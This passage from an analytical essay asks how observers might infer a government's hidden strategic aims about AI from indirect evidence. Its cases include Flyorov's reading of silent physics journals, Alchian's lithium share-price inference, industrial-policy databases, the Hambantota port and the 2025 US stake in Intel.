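These clues have two limits. Secrecy is weak evidence when a civilian buyer would also need it, as Iraq's secret purchases of aluminium tubes showed. And scholars compiled the list of clues from discovered programmes, so nobody can be sure how many clues a very careful government would leave. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it admitted in 1993 that they had existed.

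### What Flyorov read in the silence of the journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Two years later Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign physics journals. According to the science news site Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

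The silence was strong evidence because it was very unlikely without a secret programme. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on nuclear fission in 1939. It was the most exciting subject in their field, their careers depended on publishing, and most of them disliked scientific secrecy. War work on radar might have reduced the number of papers, but it would hardly have stopped everyone writing about fission while journals continued to print articles on other subjects.

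Suppose, for illustration, that such a silence had a 50 percent chance of occurring if Western governments were working on a bomb and a 2 percent chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio would be 25, and someone who initially put the probability of a bomb programme at 10 percent should have raised it to about 74 percent. The silence cost the governments almost nothing. It was an index in Jervis's sense, because physicists who wanted to hide their work had to stop publishing it. They could have disguised the gap with dull papers on fission, but that would have taken effort and required them to realise that a reader might notice it.

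Flyorov was right that the United States had a bomb programme, but it only partly explained the absence of fission papers from American journals. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, before their government had a large bomb project, because they feared that Germany would use the results. For a time, then, the journals would have looked much the same even without an American programme.

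Other warnings had also reached Moscow before his letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources had reported a major British and American effort soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The letter may have had less influence than the story suggests, but it was valuable evidence. Flyorov had reached the same conclusion as the spies without knowing what they knew, so the two clues were close to independent.

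### How Alchian found lithium in share prices

A decade later the American economist Armen Alchian used share prices to infer which metal the US government was using to develop a hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Everyone there knew about the bomb project, but the engineers would not tell the economists which metal it used. The candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Alchian looked up the producers in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply and the others had not, so he circulated a memorandum naming lithium, which RAND's head told him to withdraw.

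In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the lost study from old newspapers. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb to use solid lithium fuel. The company's shares rose from $5.13 at the end of 1953 to $8.88 on the last trading day before the test and $28.75 at the end of 1954, a gain of 461 percent over the year. Shares in the three other producers gained between 61 and 64 percent.

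Several things made the share price a good clue. Alchian already knew the government's aim and had only four candidate materials to choose between, which is far easier than discovering an unknown aim. Lithium Corporation was small and sold little besides lithium, so government orders could transform its prospects. Newhard left out Westinghouse and DuPont because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. If lithium was the fuel, there was no reason for the other producers' shares to rise as fast.

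Suppose each metal initially had a 25 percent chance of being the fuel, and the chance that only lithium shares would rise was 50 percent if lithium was the fuel and 5 percent if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and seeing that rise would increase the chance that lithium was the fuel to 77 percent.

The 5 percent may be too low, however, because makers of greases, ceramics and air conditioning were all buying more lithium. On 30 November 1953 the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents. If commercial demand alone gave the shares a 15 percent chance of rising as they did, the ratio would fall to 3.3 and the chance of lithium to 53 percent, though lithium would still have been the best guess.

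The statistical evidence is also less clear than the anecdote. Alchian remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but it did not reach $13 until March 1954. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested the months that Alchian described, using the first seven months of 1953 to define the shares' normal behaviour. By that measure, the shares did unusually well from mid-November to mid-December. When Struby also used data from later in 1954 to define normal behaviour, most of the unusual gains were not statistically significant until the end of March, after the test.

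The secret was not complete, either. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might be "the H Bomb metal", and in January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new hydrogen bomb. Some investors may have acted on this news rather than on leaked information. That would not have made the share price misleading, but Alchian could have learned much the same from a magazine. People also retell this story because he was right, while any wrong guesses other economists made from share prices about the metal or the weapon have not been written up.

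### How much of this applies to AI

Newhard suggests that analysts could study foreign stock exchanges for signs of other secret government projects. This would be much harder for AI because its commercial market is so large. Lithium Corporation, by contrast, had sales of only $2.3 million in 1953, which grew more than fivefold in three years. By about 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission was taking over half of all lithium production. A secret order big enough to double a small market would add only 1 percent to a market 100 times larger. AI companies already buy so many chips that investors might not notice a government's secret purchase, or might mistake it for ordinary growth.

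Commercial demand weakens the evidence from procurement for the same reason. Almost any country has businesses that could use AI chips, whereas a country without reactors has no civilian use for 10,000 centrifuges. The likelihood ratio for a large purchase of chips is therefore much closer to 1 than it was for Libya's order of centrifuges.

Size is also a less useful clue for AI than for nuclear programmes. An enrichment plant like Fordow can be too small to fuel a power station but large enough to supply a bomb. The most ambitious military and commercial AI projects would both use as much computing power as they could get, so a government could easily give a commercial reason for a very large computing centre, even though it would be hard to hide. Such a centre also has no obvious counterpart to uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors can measure and power stations do not need.

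Flyorov's method would also work less well on AI companies. They keep research secret from their competitors, so their silence is weak evidence of a military programme. It would be stronger evidence if researchers at public universities who had been publishing freely on one subject all stopped at once while colleagues in neighbouring subjects continued.

The record of the American estimates may be the most useful part of the nuclear evidence for observers of AI. The agencies' main mistake in the 1950s was to see a weapons aim almost everywhere, and an observer who treated every chip factory as preparation for AI would make the same mistake. But the agencies could learn from their mistakes because they could eventually see whether a country had sought a bomb. A government that privately expected AI to be decisive might never do anything as unmistakable as a nuclear test, so analysts who were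 wrong about it could stay wrong for much longer.

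## Data on the motives behind industrial policy

An observer needs to know how often governments support industries for ordinary reasons to avoid raising false alarms about chip factories. Economists now have large databases of industrial policy, meaning governments' use of subsidies, tariffs, loans or ownership to change what a country's industries produce. Most of the records come from Global Trade Alert, an independent organisation whose staff have searched ministry websites and official gazettes for new measures since 2008.

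### Which motives governments state

In *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (2024), Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues used these records to create the New Industrial Policy Observatory. It covers 75 countries and trading blocs, which together produce 94 percent of world output. A measure qualifies if officials give one of five motives for it, if it affects a listed strategic product such as semiconductors, or if it is an industrial plan. Staff take the motives from official documents and quotations from senior officials.

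Governments adopted more than 2,500 industrial policy measures in 2023, and 71 percent of them distorted trade, usually by favouring local companies over foreign ones. The table covers the trade-distorting measures for which officials gave a motive.

| Stated motive | Share of measures, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Competitiveness in a strategic industry | 37.0% |
| Climate change | 28.1% |
| National security or geopolitics | 19.7% |
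| Resilience of supply chains | 15.2% |

None of these categories covers jobs, votes or prestige, so the table cannot show how common those motives are. Governments also stated no motive for 408 of the 882 measures that affected imports and whose products the researchers could identify. The shares are based on the number of measures, so a small loan counts as much as a grant of several billion dollars.

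Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, extended the data back to 2009, for a total of 34,248 measures. Nobody had recorded motives for the earlier years, so they trained a language model on the 2023 records to infer motives from policy descriptions. When the model labelled a measure as motivated by security or geopolitics, it was right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for competitiveness. It missed a quarter of the measures meant to protect supply chains.

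A new chip subsidy is not surprising in itself, because industrial policy measures are now so common. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest total, more than 52,000 measures since 2009. Governments introduced 2.5 times as many in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic. They also announced at least 305 in the first two months of the 2026 war in the Middle East, including bans on fertiliser exports and subsidies for green energy. *GTA Monthly Roundup* (Angeles and Sancho, 2026) lists faster support for AI, chips and quantum technology among the main trends of June 2026.

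Citing national security is also weaker evidence of a hidden aim than it used to be. Martín Espejo (2025), in *Losing the Green Edge*, found that 54 percent of Western measures in the first months of 2025 cited security or geopolitics, up from 22 percent in 2023 and 2024. Suppose a government with a hidden aim for AI would cite security for 80 percent of its chip subsidies. If governments without that aim did so 22 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 3.6, and an observer who saw a subsidy justified this way should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden aim from 5 percent to 16 percent. If they did so 54 percent of the time, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate should rise to only about 7 percent.

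The list of motives has since grown. Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026) includes digital transformation, which could cover a government's announced goals for AI but not its hidden ones.

### Classifying policies by their text

*Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that governments use the same instrument for different purposes. Brazil raised tariffs on electronics to strengthen its own technology industry, while Pakistan raised tariffs on most imports to collect revenue. Only Brazil's tariffs count as industrial policy under the paper's definition, which requires that a government intend to change the make-up of the economy.

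Research assistants read 2,932 policy descriptions and sorted them into industrial policy, other policy, and descriptions with too little information to tell. The researchers trained a language model on most of these labels, then tested it on 440 descriptions not used in training. Its labels matched the human ones 94.1 percent of the time. About 9 percent of the policies it labeled as industrial policy were not, and it missed about 9 percent of those that were. The researchers then used the model to classify 47,283 national policies from 2010 to 2022.

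They also tested how well a simpler model could identify industrial policy when given only the instrument, such as a tariff or a state loan. It scored 71 percent on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 87 percent for a similar model given the text. So the kind of action a government takes is a limited guide even to its stated aims.

Which countries use industrial policy most depends on how policies are counted. Juhász and colleagues found that the richest fifth of countries adopt five to fifteen times as many industrial policies as the poorest fifth. According to Evenett and colleagues, the heaviest users in an earlier version of that dataset were Germany, Japan, Brazil, the United States and Canada, and China was not in the top ten. But the dataset left out subsidies that companies disclose, which make up most of the Chinese subsidies on record. In the Observatory's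 data, China, the European Union and the United States together account for about 53 percent of measures.

Juhász and colleagues found a clearer pattern across industries. In an average year, 4.3 percent of a country's industries receive a new industrial policy. An industry's chance of receiving one is about 2 percentage points higher if the country already specialises in exporting its products. This pattern is strongest in rich countries and does not appear in policies with other goals.

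In the Observatory's 2023 data, products with both civilian and military uses account for 25.7 percent of the trade-distorting measures. Other advanced technology, including semiconductors and medical products, accounts for 20.6 percent, and steel and aluminium for 10.1 percent. These shares overstate how much governments favour strategic products, because a measure that affects such a product enters the database even without a stated motive.

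### Six ordinary explanations for a chip subsidy

Each ordinary explanation predicts something about how a government would design its support.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Market failure | Money for research and for new producers that private investors neglect |
| Supply security | Factories making the chips that local industries use, with a duty to serve them in a shortage |
| Jobs in particular districts | Sites in politically valuable places, announcements before elections, and many workers for the money |
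| Lobbying | Money for large, established companies, with few conditions |
| Retaliation | Support for the same products soon after a rival subsidises them |
| Prestige and imitation | Ambitious public targets, and the most advanced chips whether or not local buyers need them |

**Market failure.** Chipmakers learn by producing, and some of what they learn benefits other companies, so private investors may spend too little. Evenett and colleagues found more measures in countries where the private sector gets less credit, as this explanation predicts if governments are filling gaps in finance. But the classic argument is for helping new industries, whereas rich countries mostly support industries that already export successfully. South Korea, for example, gives large tax credits to its chip industry, which already leads the world in memory chips. Evenett and colleagues' 2025 paper reports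 a shift towards less established products after 2020, but the relationship is not statistically significant when they estimate it separately for richer and poorer countries.

**Supply security.** Japan's support for the first factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built in Kumamoto fits supply security better than preparation for AI. Japan promised up to 476 billion yen to the factory, which makes older kinds of chips for cameras and cars. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso own shares in it. Japanese law requires such plants to produce for at least ten years and to help in a shortage. Evenett and colleagues found that before about 2018, governments worldwide gave less support to products they imported from geopolitically distant countries, as measured by differences in voting at the United Nations. In recent years governments have given these products more support.

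In 2024 the European Commission approved 5 billion euros of German aid for a TSMC plant in Dresden that should employ about 2,000 people. That is 2.5 million euros per direct job, so direct employment alone is a poor explanation for the aid. Suppliers will hire too, and politicians may value a famous factory more than its payroll. Because this is an ordinary plant for car and industrial chips, the case suggests that a high subsidy per job is weak evidence of a hidden aim.

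Evenett and colleagues found that governments adopted more industrial policy measures in 2023 if they had an election that year or the next. The link appears only after they account for other differences between countries, and it rests on a single year of data, so it is weak evidence that elections cause subsidies. It also does not show whether the money went to contested districts.

**Lobbying.** In December 2022 South Korea's parliament set the tax credit for large chipmakers at 8 percent of their investment. The industry complained, the government proposed 15 percent, and parliament agreed in March 2023. The largest beneficiaries were Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the country's most powerful companies. The general preference for successful exporters also fits lobbying, since such companies have money and access to ministers. It fits caution just as well, because officials who fear wasting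 public money may choose companies that have already succeeded. (Estimates of how much lobbies influence trade policy disagree too widely to settle the matter.)

**Retaliation.** When China, the European Union or the United States subsidised a product between 2021 and 2023, there was on average a 73.8 percent chance that each of the others would subsidise the same product within a year. Nobody can tell how much of this apparent retaliation is real without knowing how often these governments would have subsidised the product anyway. If that rate were 65 percent, most of the matches would be coincidences. A single programme can also cover hundreds of products and so match many foreign subsidies at once.

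Martín Espejo (2026) reports in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* that between one-third and two-thirds of subsidies in 2009–2016 followed a rival's within a year. After 2020, the share was often more than 60 or 80 percent. But the annual number of measures also rose, from about 1,100 before 2020 to nearly 1,900, which would have produced more matches even if no government had been responding to the others.

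The regressions in the 2025 paper by Evenett and colleagues are a better test, because they account for changes that affect a product in every country. They show that in recent years governments have added more support for products that other large exporters were already supporting. However, this pattern is not statistically significant when the researchers split the data at 2020 and estimate it separately for richer and poorer countries. When they split the measures by motive, the pattern appears only for those meant to protect security or supply chains. Retaliation is therefore a plausible reason for some chip subsidies, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the 73.8 percent figure suggests.

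The European Union adopted its own Chips Act in 2023, with a target of 20 percent of world chip production by 2030, about twice its share at the time. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the Union's spending, reported an official forecast of only 11.7 percent for that year. A round-number target far beyond what the money could achieve suggests that a government wants prestige, although governments also use bold targets to attract private investors. Imitation is hard to separate from retaliation, since both follow another country's example. A government that is only imitating would copy a programme even if the foreign subsidy did not harm its own exporters.

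Supply security explains Japan's support for the Kumamoto plant better than its support for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make some of the world's most advanced chips. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, although Japanese companies buy few chips of this kind. The government could be seeking prestige or preparing for AI. Its interest in AI was already public, since in 2024 it announced a plan to spend at least 10 trillion yen on AI and semiconductors by 2030. A hidden aim would have to go further, such as preparing for wars that the government expects AI to decide.

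### Checking whether a stated motive is a cover story

Governments can lie about their reasons, but Juhász and colleagues take policy documents at face value and do not try to detect hidden intentions. They argue that governments often have good reason to announce their real goals, because most industrial policy works only if private companies respond to it. A ministry that wants companies to build chip factories has to tell them so. This argument covers only the immediate goal, because the companies do not need to know why the ministry wants the chips.

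Governments may also have legal reasons to state one motive rather than another. World trade rules allow exceptions for national security, so a government that wants to protect jobs may call its policy a security measure. Martín Espejo found that governments cite security much more often for import and export restrictions than for subsidies. They may use restrictions mainly when security is at stake, or they may cite security because restrictions need a stronger legal defence. A false security motive would make an ordinary policy look strategic, which is the opposite of the error that a hidden aim would cause.

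An observer can compare a measure's stated motive with where the money went, and on average the two are related. According to Evenett and colleagues, since 2020 measures described as protecting security or supply chains have gone more to products imported from geopolitically distant countries, while those described as promoting competitiveness have gone more to products in which the country was losing ground. These patterns would be unlikely if the stated motives were only for show.

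Climate policies match their stated motive less well. Many governments cite climate change, but low-carbon products such as solar panels receive a fairly small share of support, and much of the money goes to energy-intensive industries such as steel. Evenett and colleagues explain that making these industries more efficient can greatly reduce emissions. But steel producers are also experienced lobbyists, so climate change could be a convenient reason to pay them.

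The conditions attached to the money help to distinguish these explanations, especially conditions that the government could have left out. A government that cares about emissions would require steelmakers to reduce them and reclaim the money if they did not, whereas one that was rewarding a lobby would have little reason to do so. The Dresden chip plant must give priority to certain orders during a shortage. This is consistent with a concern for supply security, but European law requires the same of every plant with that legal status, so the condition is weak evidence of what the German government wanted.

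The observer can also check what the government left unfunded. After a factory makes chips on a silicon wafer, other plants, mostly in Asia, cut them apart and package them. A government that paid for wafers but ignored packaging would remain vulnerable to the shortages it said it feared. A government secretly preparing for advanced AI would need fast memory, advanced packaging and a lot of electricity as well as chips. If it paid for none of these other inputs and had no other way to get them, that would be evidence against the hidden aim.

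These checks can show that a stated motive is incomplete without showing what the real one was. If a supply programme ignores packaging, its real aim may be job creation, but the ministry may also have run out of money or planned badly.

### Hambantota and the supposed debt trap

In a well-known case, observers inferred a hidden aim from China's willingness to finance an unprofitable port at Hambantota, Sri Lanka. In 2007 a Chinese state bank lent Sri Lanka 307 million dollars to start building the port, which attracted few ships. In 2017 Sri Lanka leased it for 99 years to China Merchants, a Chinese state-owned company, for 1.12 billion dollars. Earlier that year, Brahma Chellaney, an Indian writer on strategy, had warned in *China's Debt-Trap Diplomacy* that China was using loans to gain control over poorer countries. Many people concluded that China had financed a port it expected to fail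 so that it could take the port when Sri Lanka couldn't repay.

Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire (2021), in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth*, found that Sri Lanka's Hambantota port project did not begin in China. Canada's aid agency had paid a Canadian engineering company to study the port's feasibility, and a Danish company produced a second study in 2006. Sri Lanka asked India and the United States for money before it turned to China. Hambantota was the home district of Mahinda Rajapaksa, who became president in 2005. The Danish consultants recommended expanding the port only after its first part had earned money, but Rajapaksa's government borrowed another $757 million from China and expanded it without waiting.

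The loans for the port were not the main cause of Sri Lanka's financial trouble either. Brautigam and Rithmire calculate that they accounted for only about 5 percent of the 4.5 billion dollars that the country had to pay its lenders in 2017. Sri Lanka leased out the port to raise cash, rather than surrendering it in place of a payment. It added the money from the lease to its foreign currency reserves and still owed the Chinese bank for the port.

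The port's location and poor prospects are therefore better evidence of Rajapaksa's aims than of China's. China had ordinary reasons to lend, since the bank earned interest and a Chinese company got the construction contract. For the loan to have been a trap, Chinese officials would have had to foresee that a currency crisis ten years later would lead a new Sri Lankan government to lease out the port. Brautigam and Rithmire add that Chinese banks had never seized an asset from any country. If China were using loans as traps, there should be more cases like Hambantota among the many projects it has financed.

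Those who still see a strategic aim have a stronger argument than the debt trap. Hambantota is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and a Chinese state company holds a 99-year lease there. In *How China Got Sri Lanka to Cough Up a Port* (2018), the journalist Maria Abi-Habib quoted a former Sri Lankan foreign secretary as saying that intelligence sharing had been part of the discussions with China. In August 2022, a Chinese ship that tracks satellites and missiles docked at Hambantota despite India's objections. AidData, a US research group that studies Chinese lending, ranked the port in *Harboring Global Ambitions* (2023) as the most likely site for a future Chinese naval base.

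The ship's visit is more probable if China values military access than if it cares only about trade. But the visit came fifteen years after the first loan, so it is better evidence of what China wanted in 2022 than of what it planned in 2007. The former official's account is the only one of these clues about the early negotiations, and the interest in intelligence it describes is much less than a plan to take the port. The evidence fits what Yarhi-Milo calls an opportunistic state, which would like a stronger position and accepts one when it has to give up little to get it. India still has reason to prepare for Chinese warships at Hambantota, even if nobody in Beijing had planned for them when the bank made the loan.

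## Case study: the United States takes a stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel, an American chipmaker that had lost nearly $19 billion the year before. As with the port at Hambantota, the terms were strange enough that some observers looked for a strategic plan behind them.

A writer on an internet forum argued that month that the stake was a weak sign that US officials saw AI as strategically vital. The writer considered both the money a government spends on an action and the political harm it suffers, and gave more weight to the political harm. The stake cost little or no money, because the government paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel. But state ownership of companies offends many Republicans, so the stake seemed to do a Republican administration notable political harm. Officials said that taxpayers should get something in return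 for the grants. The writer thought this explanation was partly true but too weak a reason for such a drastic step.

The writer found it plausible that influential officials outside the public eye had pushed the deal through to gain closer control of chip production, in case AI became a severe threat to national security. If the government had only wanted more chip factories in America, it could have paid for them with grants, but shares could give it power over what the company did.

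For the same reason, the writer ranked the stake as a much stronger sign than export controls on AI chips, which seemed to require almost no money and lose almost no votes. The writer also ranked it above the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. That law cost a lot of money but lost the government little political support, because few voters have heard of it. Still, the writer called the stake only a weak indicator, accepted that other explanations were possible, and admitted that it is hard to judge a whole government's opinion without historical examples or current data.

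A month before the deal, the administration had published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover, so its belief that AI mattered was public and didn't have to be inferred from costs. A hidden aim would have to go further, such as wanting to control chip production in an AI emergency.

### The grants that became shares

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022 with support from both parties and provided more than $52 billion for the chip industry. Its supporters had several reasons for backing it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the law to shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic, which turned the Biden administration's attention to supply chains and China's place in them. Factories in Taiwan make more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the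 Washington think tank CSIS. Jobs were another reason, and the Commerce Department said that its support for Intel would help create more than 30,000 of them.

Intel became the law's largest beneficiary. In November 2024 the department agreed to pay it up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. As Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, explains, Intel would receive the money as it reached construction milestones, and the government could withhold payments if it failed to finish a project in time. Intel had also won about $3 billion under a programme called Secure Enclave, to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. (Richard Paisner is a shareholder who is suing Intel's directors and the Commerce Department over the stake, so his account of their motives is an allegation.)

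President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing". Later that month he set up an office to negotiate "much better deals" with the companies the act supported. Intel had received only $2.2 billion by then, and the administration put the rest of its funding on hold, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

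On 22 August 2025, Intel announced the terms of the deal that followed. They include a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. A foundry is a business that makes chips, including chips other companies designed.

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares | 433.3 million at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of Intel |
| Payment | $8.9 billion: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave |
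| Control | No board seat and no governance or information rights; the government votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
| Warrant | A five-year right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel no longer owns at least 51 percent of its foundry business |
| Earlier grants | The government gives up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion already paid, or to share in the profits from it |

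The government received about two-thirds of its shares in Intel when the deal closed, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. The rest are in escrow until Intel meets milestones under the defence programme.

### Which explanations fit the contract

If officials wanted to control Intel in an AI emergency, they negotiated badly. They got no say in what Intel makes or who may buy its products, and no right to see its plans. They also gave up their power under the grant agreement to hold back money until Intel built what it had promised. The deal released the unpaid CHIPS Act grants at once, in exchange for shares that the government must usually vote as Intel's directors wish.

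The same administration had obtained much stronger rights from other companies. In June 2025 it took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto major business decisions (Council on Foreign Relations, *How the Government Invests*). A month later it made a ten-year agreement to buy all the magnets produced by the rare-earth company MP Materials. Officials therefore knew how to get a veto or a claim on a company's output, but the Intel deal contains neither.

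The stake added little to the president's existing power over Intel, though it might bring some informal influence, since Intel's managers may hesitate to refuse a president whose government is a large shareholder. Trump had already put pressure on the company before the government owned any shares. On 7 August he called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over past investments in Chinese companies, and four days later Tan was at the White House. In an emergency the president could also have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its defence orders first.

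Officials may have left out control rights to hide an aim of controlling Intel, but they would then have given up most of that control.

The warrant is better evidence of a purpose. If Intel sold most of its foundry business, the government could buy roughly 220 million more shares at $20 each. Trump valued the original stake at about $11 billion, or $25 a share. At that price, the government's use of the warrant would have cost the other shareholders only about $1 billion. By late November 2026 the shares were at $57.40, and it would have cost them about $8 billion. Intel's directors therefore have more reason to keep the foundry as the share price rises.

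A sale of the foundry was a real possibility. Two weeks before the deal, Fortune (2025) reported that four former Intel directors wanted to turn the foundry into an independent company, which they said would protect national security. CSIS describes Intel as the only company headquartered in the United States that can make advanced chips. The warrant is good evidence that somebody in the government cared about the foundry, but it is weak evidence of why. A government preparing for AI would want to keep such a foundry in American hands, but so would one that feared only that a war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips for computers and weapons.

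The official reason, a return for taxpayers, also fits much of the contract. "We should get an equity stake for our money," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that week, according to Fortune (2025). The government paid less than the market price and took a passive role, as an investor might. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the stake "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", meaning a state-owned investment fund. But a government that cared only about profit would have wanted a warrant it could use whenever the share price rose, whatever happened to the foundry.

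The investment has done well so far, although the value of the shares fell from about $40.6 billion on 27 October 2026 to close to $25 billion a month later, after Intel's worst day on the stock market since 1974. The overall gain cannot show what officials expected when they made the deal.

Intel needed help. *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025) reports that Intel lost another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025 and planned to cut its workforce by a quarter that year. The technology writer M. G. Siegler had predicted on 31 December 2024 that the government would rescue Intel within a year. He explains in *The US Government Inside Intel* that he thought supporting an American chipmaker was a win for either political party. One correct forecast proves little, but it shows that a well-informed observer could expect government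 help without assuming a secret plan for AI.

But the deal is odd for a rescue. When the government saved General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, it put in nearly $50 billion and took about 60 percent of the company. Intel got only grants that it had already won and that the administration was withholding, so the government could have helped it just as much by paying the grants without taking a stake.

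### A deadline on Friday

The deal looks less peculiar when seen as presidential bargaining. Trump told reporters that he had proposed the partnership to Tan at their meeting and that Tan had agreed. Court papers from Paisner's lawsuit, which journalists reported in November 2026, describe what happened next. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The president expected to announce the deal that Friday.

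Shapiro accepted that Intel's board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for example in its dealings with customers. According to its minutes, the board did not find the proposed terms attractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

Trump was bargaining with other chip companies in the same way. By his own account in the Deccan Herald, he asked Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that August for 20 percent of its revenue from certain sales to China and settled for 15. He later asked for 50 percent on a more powerful chip and accepted 25, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

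Bargaining explains the haste, the price and the lack of control rights. It also answers the forum writer's question about why the government needed shares. Trump thought the grants were a bad deal and wanted something in return, and a company short of cash could most easily pay in shares. Bargaining does not explain the foundry warrant, which looks more like the work of officials worried about where America's chips would come from. The deal may well have had no single aim, because it needed the agreement of the president, the Commerce Department and Intel's board, and each could have had a different reason.

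The court papers are mostly Intel's notes and minutes, so they show what officials told the company rather than what officials told each other. Intel's lawyers dispute that the board gave in to pressure and say it negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Shapiro did not mention AI in his reported remarks, but this is only slight evidence that there was no secret plan, because an official with such a plan would be unlikely to have explained it to Intel's finance chief.

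### What the mention of AI was worth

In the announcement, Lutnick said the administration was still committed to American "dominance in artificial intelligence" and to stronger national security. Price and colleagues also list the AI race with China among Trump's reasons for wanting more American chip production.

This is good evidence that AI was one of the administration's public reasons for supporting chipmakers, but poor evidence of a hidden aim, because by 2025 a commerce secretary could be expected to mention AI when announcing almost any deal about chips. Suppose that officials with a secret plan for an AI emergency would mention AI in such an announcement 90 percent of the time, and officials without one 75 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 20 percent estimate that such a plan exists to 23 percent. Officials anxious to hide the plan might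 avoid mentioning AI, and the ratio would then fall below 1.

Intel was also an odd choice for a government seeking control of AI chips, because it had largely missed the AI boom. At the time, Nvidia designed the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. The stake makes more sense as insurance against losing access to chips made in Taiwan. That insurance would be useful in an AI emergency, but the government had many other reasons to want it.

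### How much political cost the president paid

The forum argument depends heavily on the deal hurting Trump politically, but its evidence for that is thin: a post by Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and the general mood among conservatives. A Republican president loses few of his own voters when Democrats criticize him. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, called the deal "corporate extortion", but he would probably have opposed Trump on most things anyway.

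Some of the criticism came from the president's own side. The Republican senator Todd Young, who had drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, said the law was never meant to have the government take a major stake in a company like Intel. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) called the stake a costly mistake and "an affront to American free enterprise". But many Republicans soon accepted the stake. Five days after the deal, Fortune carried an Associated Press article headlined "Republicans discover socialism isn't so bad when they do it".

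Trump treated the stake as an achievement, posting that the United States had paid nothing for the shares and promising more deals like it. Owning part of Intel might have embarrassed a conventional free-market Republican, but it suited a president who had built his reputation on making deals. The forum writer seems to have worked out how the stake would hurt the party and then assumed that it would hurt the president in the same way.

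The administration took a legal risk, which the forum argument leaves out. Laura Taylor-Kale (2026), an assistant secretary of defence under Biden, points out in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that earlier governments used the same laws to offer grants and loans, not to become shareholders. She thinks the change may be illegal. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows it, and a federal court in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. If the government loses, it may have to give up the shares. The administration's willingness to run that risk shows that it wanted the stake, but not why.

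The writer's ranking has a separate problem, because cost alone does not make an action informative. Export controls that apply only to a few AI chips may cost a government little, but a desire for jobs or taxpayer returns cannot explain them. They could therefore be better evidence of what the government thinks about AI than a more expensive action with several ordinary motives.

### The stakes that followed

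In August 2025 an observer could reasonably have thought that a stake in Intel was an extraordinary step. It soon looked more like a habit. By 30 July 2026 the US government had announced 37 deals involving ownership since the start of 2025, worth $27.6 billion, according to Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations. The Commerce Department took part in 24 of them, the Defense Department in seven, the government's development bank in six and the Energy Department in two. (Some deals involved more than one agency.)

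The number kept rising. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, reports that by late October the Council had counted 43 deals and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, had counted 40. The totals differ partly because Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies rather than deals and leaves out the development bank. Both figures include agreements that are not final, and no government agency publishes a complete list.

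Critical minerals dominated at first, with nine of the first 16 deals in the Council's tracker. Later deals spread to other industries.

| Industry | Examples | Possible connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | MP Materials, Trilogy Metals | Indirect, through electronics and weapons |
| Steel | U.S. Steel | Very little |
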